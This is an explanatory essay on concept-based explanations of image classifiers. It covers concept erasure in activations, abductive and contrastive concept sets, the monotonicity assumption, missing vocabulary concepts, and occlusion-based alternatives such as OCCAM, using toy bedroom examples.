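If a concept is spread over many units, researchers can erase its vector from the activations instead. The simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that points along the vector, but this also affects related concepts. Suppose the vector for "bed" is (1, 0), the vector for "pillow" is (0.8, 0.6), and an image has the activations (2, 1). Each concept's score is the dot product of its vector with the activations, which is 2 for bed and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 for pillow. Subtracting the part along the bed vector leaves (0, 1), and the pillow score drops to 0.6.

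In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues propose a method that keeps the other scores fixed. Among all activations with the desired scores, it chooses those closest to the original. Here only (0, 3.67) gives a bed score of 0 and a pillow score of 2.2, so the second activation rises from 1 to 3.67. A class score equal to the second activation would rise by the same amount, even though it doesn't depend on the first activation, which is the one the bed vector points along.

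They also tested two existing methods. LEACE uses labelled images to find the smallest change to the activations after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. If every labelled image with a bed also shows a nightstand, LEACE can't separate the two concepts and removes both. SpLiCE approximates the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and deletes one of them. For VGG-19, the approximation alone often changed the prediction, so the researchers dropped SpLiCE for that network.

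For networks other than CLIP, the activations are translated into CLIP's space, the concept is erased there and the result is translated back. This procedure was checked with separately trained detectors that give about 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not. On one set of images, the detector for horns gave 0.77 with ResNet-18's original activations, 0.65 after translation and 0.42 after erasure, so the erased concept was still partly detectable. With VGG-19, translation alone lowered the value for horns from 0.99 to 0.44 and raised the value for wings from 0.00 to 0.33.

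Also, erasing a concept that the image lacks can add a little of it instead of removing it. For example, an image of a car can have a negative score for "flight", and setting that score to zero moves the activations towards flight.

### Sets of concepts that keep or change the answer

Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts the model relies on when other concepts can produce the same output. Suppose a classifier outputs "bedroom" if it detects a bed, or if it detects both a nightstand and a lamp, and a photograph shows all three. Removing any one of them leaves the output unchanged, so testing each concept separately would wrongly suggest that the model relies on none of them.

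Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of set. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction, as in the earlier single-image test of sufficiency, and is minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped without losing that guarantee. This photograph has two, {bed} and {nightstand, lamp}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Here, these are {bed, nightstand} and {bed, lamp}, because the prediction holds as long as either abductive set is intact. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and one of the search algorithms uses this to find both kinds together.

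Checking directly whether one of 300 concepts guarantees the prediction would require trying all 2²⁹⁹ combinations of the others. The researchers avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. They then only need to erase every concept outside the set being tested at once and check whether the prediction stays the same.

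The toy classifier is monotonic, but a small change breaks the assumption. Suppose a room with a bed counts as a bedroom unless it has a desk and no lamp, in which case it counts as an office. A photograph shows a bed, a desk and a lamp. Erasing both the desk and the lamp keeps the label "bedroom", so the quick check accepts {bed}. But erasing only the lamp changes the label to "office", so the correct set is {bed, lamp}.

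### How far the guarantee held

The experiments covered CLIP used as a classifier, two ResNet-18s and two VGG-19s. The networks sorted images into ten kinds of animals and objects or ten kinds of land seen from a satellite. The researchers drew the concepts from about 13,000 common words in image captions. After filtering, they kept the words with the strongest average scores in each network: 150 for CLIP, 300 for each ResNet and 200 for each VGG.

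Monotonicity held only partly. The researchers took abductive sets that had passed the quick check and restored up to ten random concepts. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of the checks for lakes that a VGG-19 had mistaken for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers that a ResNet-18 had mistaken for crops. Many of the abductive sets are therefore "usually sufficient" rather than guaranteed to preserve the prediction. The contrastive sets are more reliable, because the researchers erase the set and see the prediction change. The faster searches still need monotonicity to ensure that a set is as small as possible, because they try dropping only one concept at a time.

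In most of the image groups studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. Keeping "taxi" was sufficient for 86% of the cars that one ResNet-18 had classified correctly. But "plate" was sufficient for 99% of the satellite images of annual crops, which presumably don't show plates, so its vector must represent something else. The researchers treat irrelevant concepts as signs that a model uses spurious cues, though they accept that the translation into CLIP's space may cause some of them.

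They also used an image generator to remove concepts from the pictures themselves, for example the sea and the freight from pictures of ships. Erasing these concepts from the activations had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their class. The activations still had positive scores for the removed concepts, and the researchers conclude that networks infer concepts from context. A simpler explanation is that the ship was still visible and that the vector for "sea" partly represents ships. In that case, erasing "sea" also removes some of the evidence for the ship, so the change in prediction doesn't show that the model relies on the sea.

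### When the vocabulary lacks a relevant concept

The guarantee covers only the concepts in the vocabulary. The method that protects the other scores changes activations only along the concept vectors, so everything else stays as it was in that image. With 150 concepts, at least 362 of CLIP's 512 independent directions stay unchanged.

The test can sometimes show that the vocabulary is missing something the model relies on. If the toy vocabulary contains "nightstand" and "lamp" but not "bed", erasing both concepts from the photograph with all three objects does not change the model's answer, "bedroom". The smallest sufficient set is then empty and no contrastive set exists, so something outside the vocabulary supports the prediction.

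Canizales and colleagues use this as a test of vocabulary size. With CLIP and 150 concepts, erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction for at least 75% of images with each of the three methods. They then computed explanations only for images whose prediction changed, so the good coverage they report applies only to those images. A changed prediction is also weak evidence that the vocabulary is complete, because erasing 150 directions removes a lot of information whatever the words mean. Erasing 150 random directions would remove, on average, 29% of the squared length of a random vector with 512 numbers. The choice of words did matter, though, because erasing 150 words chosen by frequency changed fewer than 37.5% of predictions with two of the methods.

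In other cases, the test doesn't reveal that the vocabulary lacks a concept the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier answers "bedroom" only if it sees both a bed and a watermark, and the vocabulary lacks "watermark". Erasing the bed changes the answer and keeping it preserves the answer, so {bed} is both an abductive and a contrastive explanation. But keeping the bed guarantees the answer only if the watermark is also present.

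The test can wrongly indicate that the model relies on beds when it ignores them. In the earlier TCAV example, the class score was twice the second activation, which responds to watermarks, but the vector for "bed" was (0.8, 0.6). For an image with activations (1, 1), subtracting the component along this vector leaves (−0.12, 0.16), so the class score falls from 2 to 0.32. Even when we intervene on the activations, a concept therefore still gets false credit for the effect of an omitted one if its vector mixes the two.

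### When leaving something out is harmless

One could object that every explanation leaves something out, including those people give each other. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), finds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes in a biased way. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?", a question one can answer completely without knowing every cause. If someone asks why a photograph is a "bedroom" and not a "utility room", the walls and floor are irrelevant because both rooms have them.

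This justifies some short lists but not others. For the toy classifier, {bed} correctly answers what is enough for "bedroom", because the nightstand and lamp make no difference while the bed is there. It would mislead someone who asked what to remove to change the answer, because that question needs a contrastive set. Real images offer far more choice. For the correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 548 abductive sets per image. Most of the explanations had eight concepts or fewer, well under the 32-concept limit. Still, whoever picks the one to show decides which part of the model's behaviour the reader sees.

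A concept list that doesn't fully determine the model's output need not mislead readers if it includes the size of the residual. If removing the bed lowers a score by 2.5 points and the explanation lists another 1.5 points as unexplained, the reader knows how much is missing. However, the effects of the listed concepts have to be measured by intervention, because a regression can attribute to the bed part of the effect that belongs in the residual. According to Miller's survey, people also find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a causal explanation.

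### Exposing a concept that nobody has listed

A researcher can test whether a concept list omits something the model needs by keeping the listed concepts and changing everything else. For example, they could cut the bed out of a bedroom photograph and paste it into pictures from other sources. If the model also needs a watermark that was in the original photograph, its score falls to 0, which shows that "bed" wasn't sufficient. This test works even when no concept list includes the watermark, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

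Removing parts of an image can show what a classifier relies on without starting from a fixed list of concepts. In *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal language model names the items it detects in each image, a second model outlines each item, and a third paints it out. The explanation reports how far the classifier's confidence falls when each item is removed. This could reveal reliance on a visible watermark even if no commonsense list links watermarks with bedrooms. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also avoids the problem of concept vectors that mix two concepts.

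The method still depends on the language model mentioning the watermark, and it discards anything the second model can't outline, which would probably include a blur over the whole picture. Russo and colleagues also remove only one concept at a time, so they would miss the bed in the toy photograph with all three objects. Some of the highest-ranked concepts for a class of parrots were "parrot" and "macaw", which reveal little about how the classifier recognises a parrot.

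A researcher can cover each region of an image in turn, without naming any concepts beforehand, and then look at the regions that affect the model's output. The researcher can confirm a suspected cue by adding it to images of other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags. To test a cue without a location, such as blur or a colour cast, the researcher has to think of it first and then edit the whole image.
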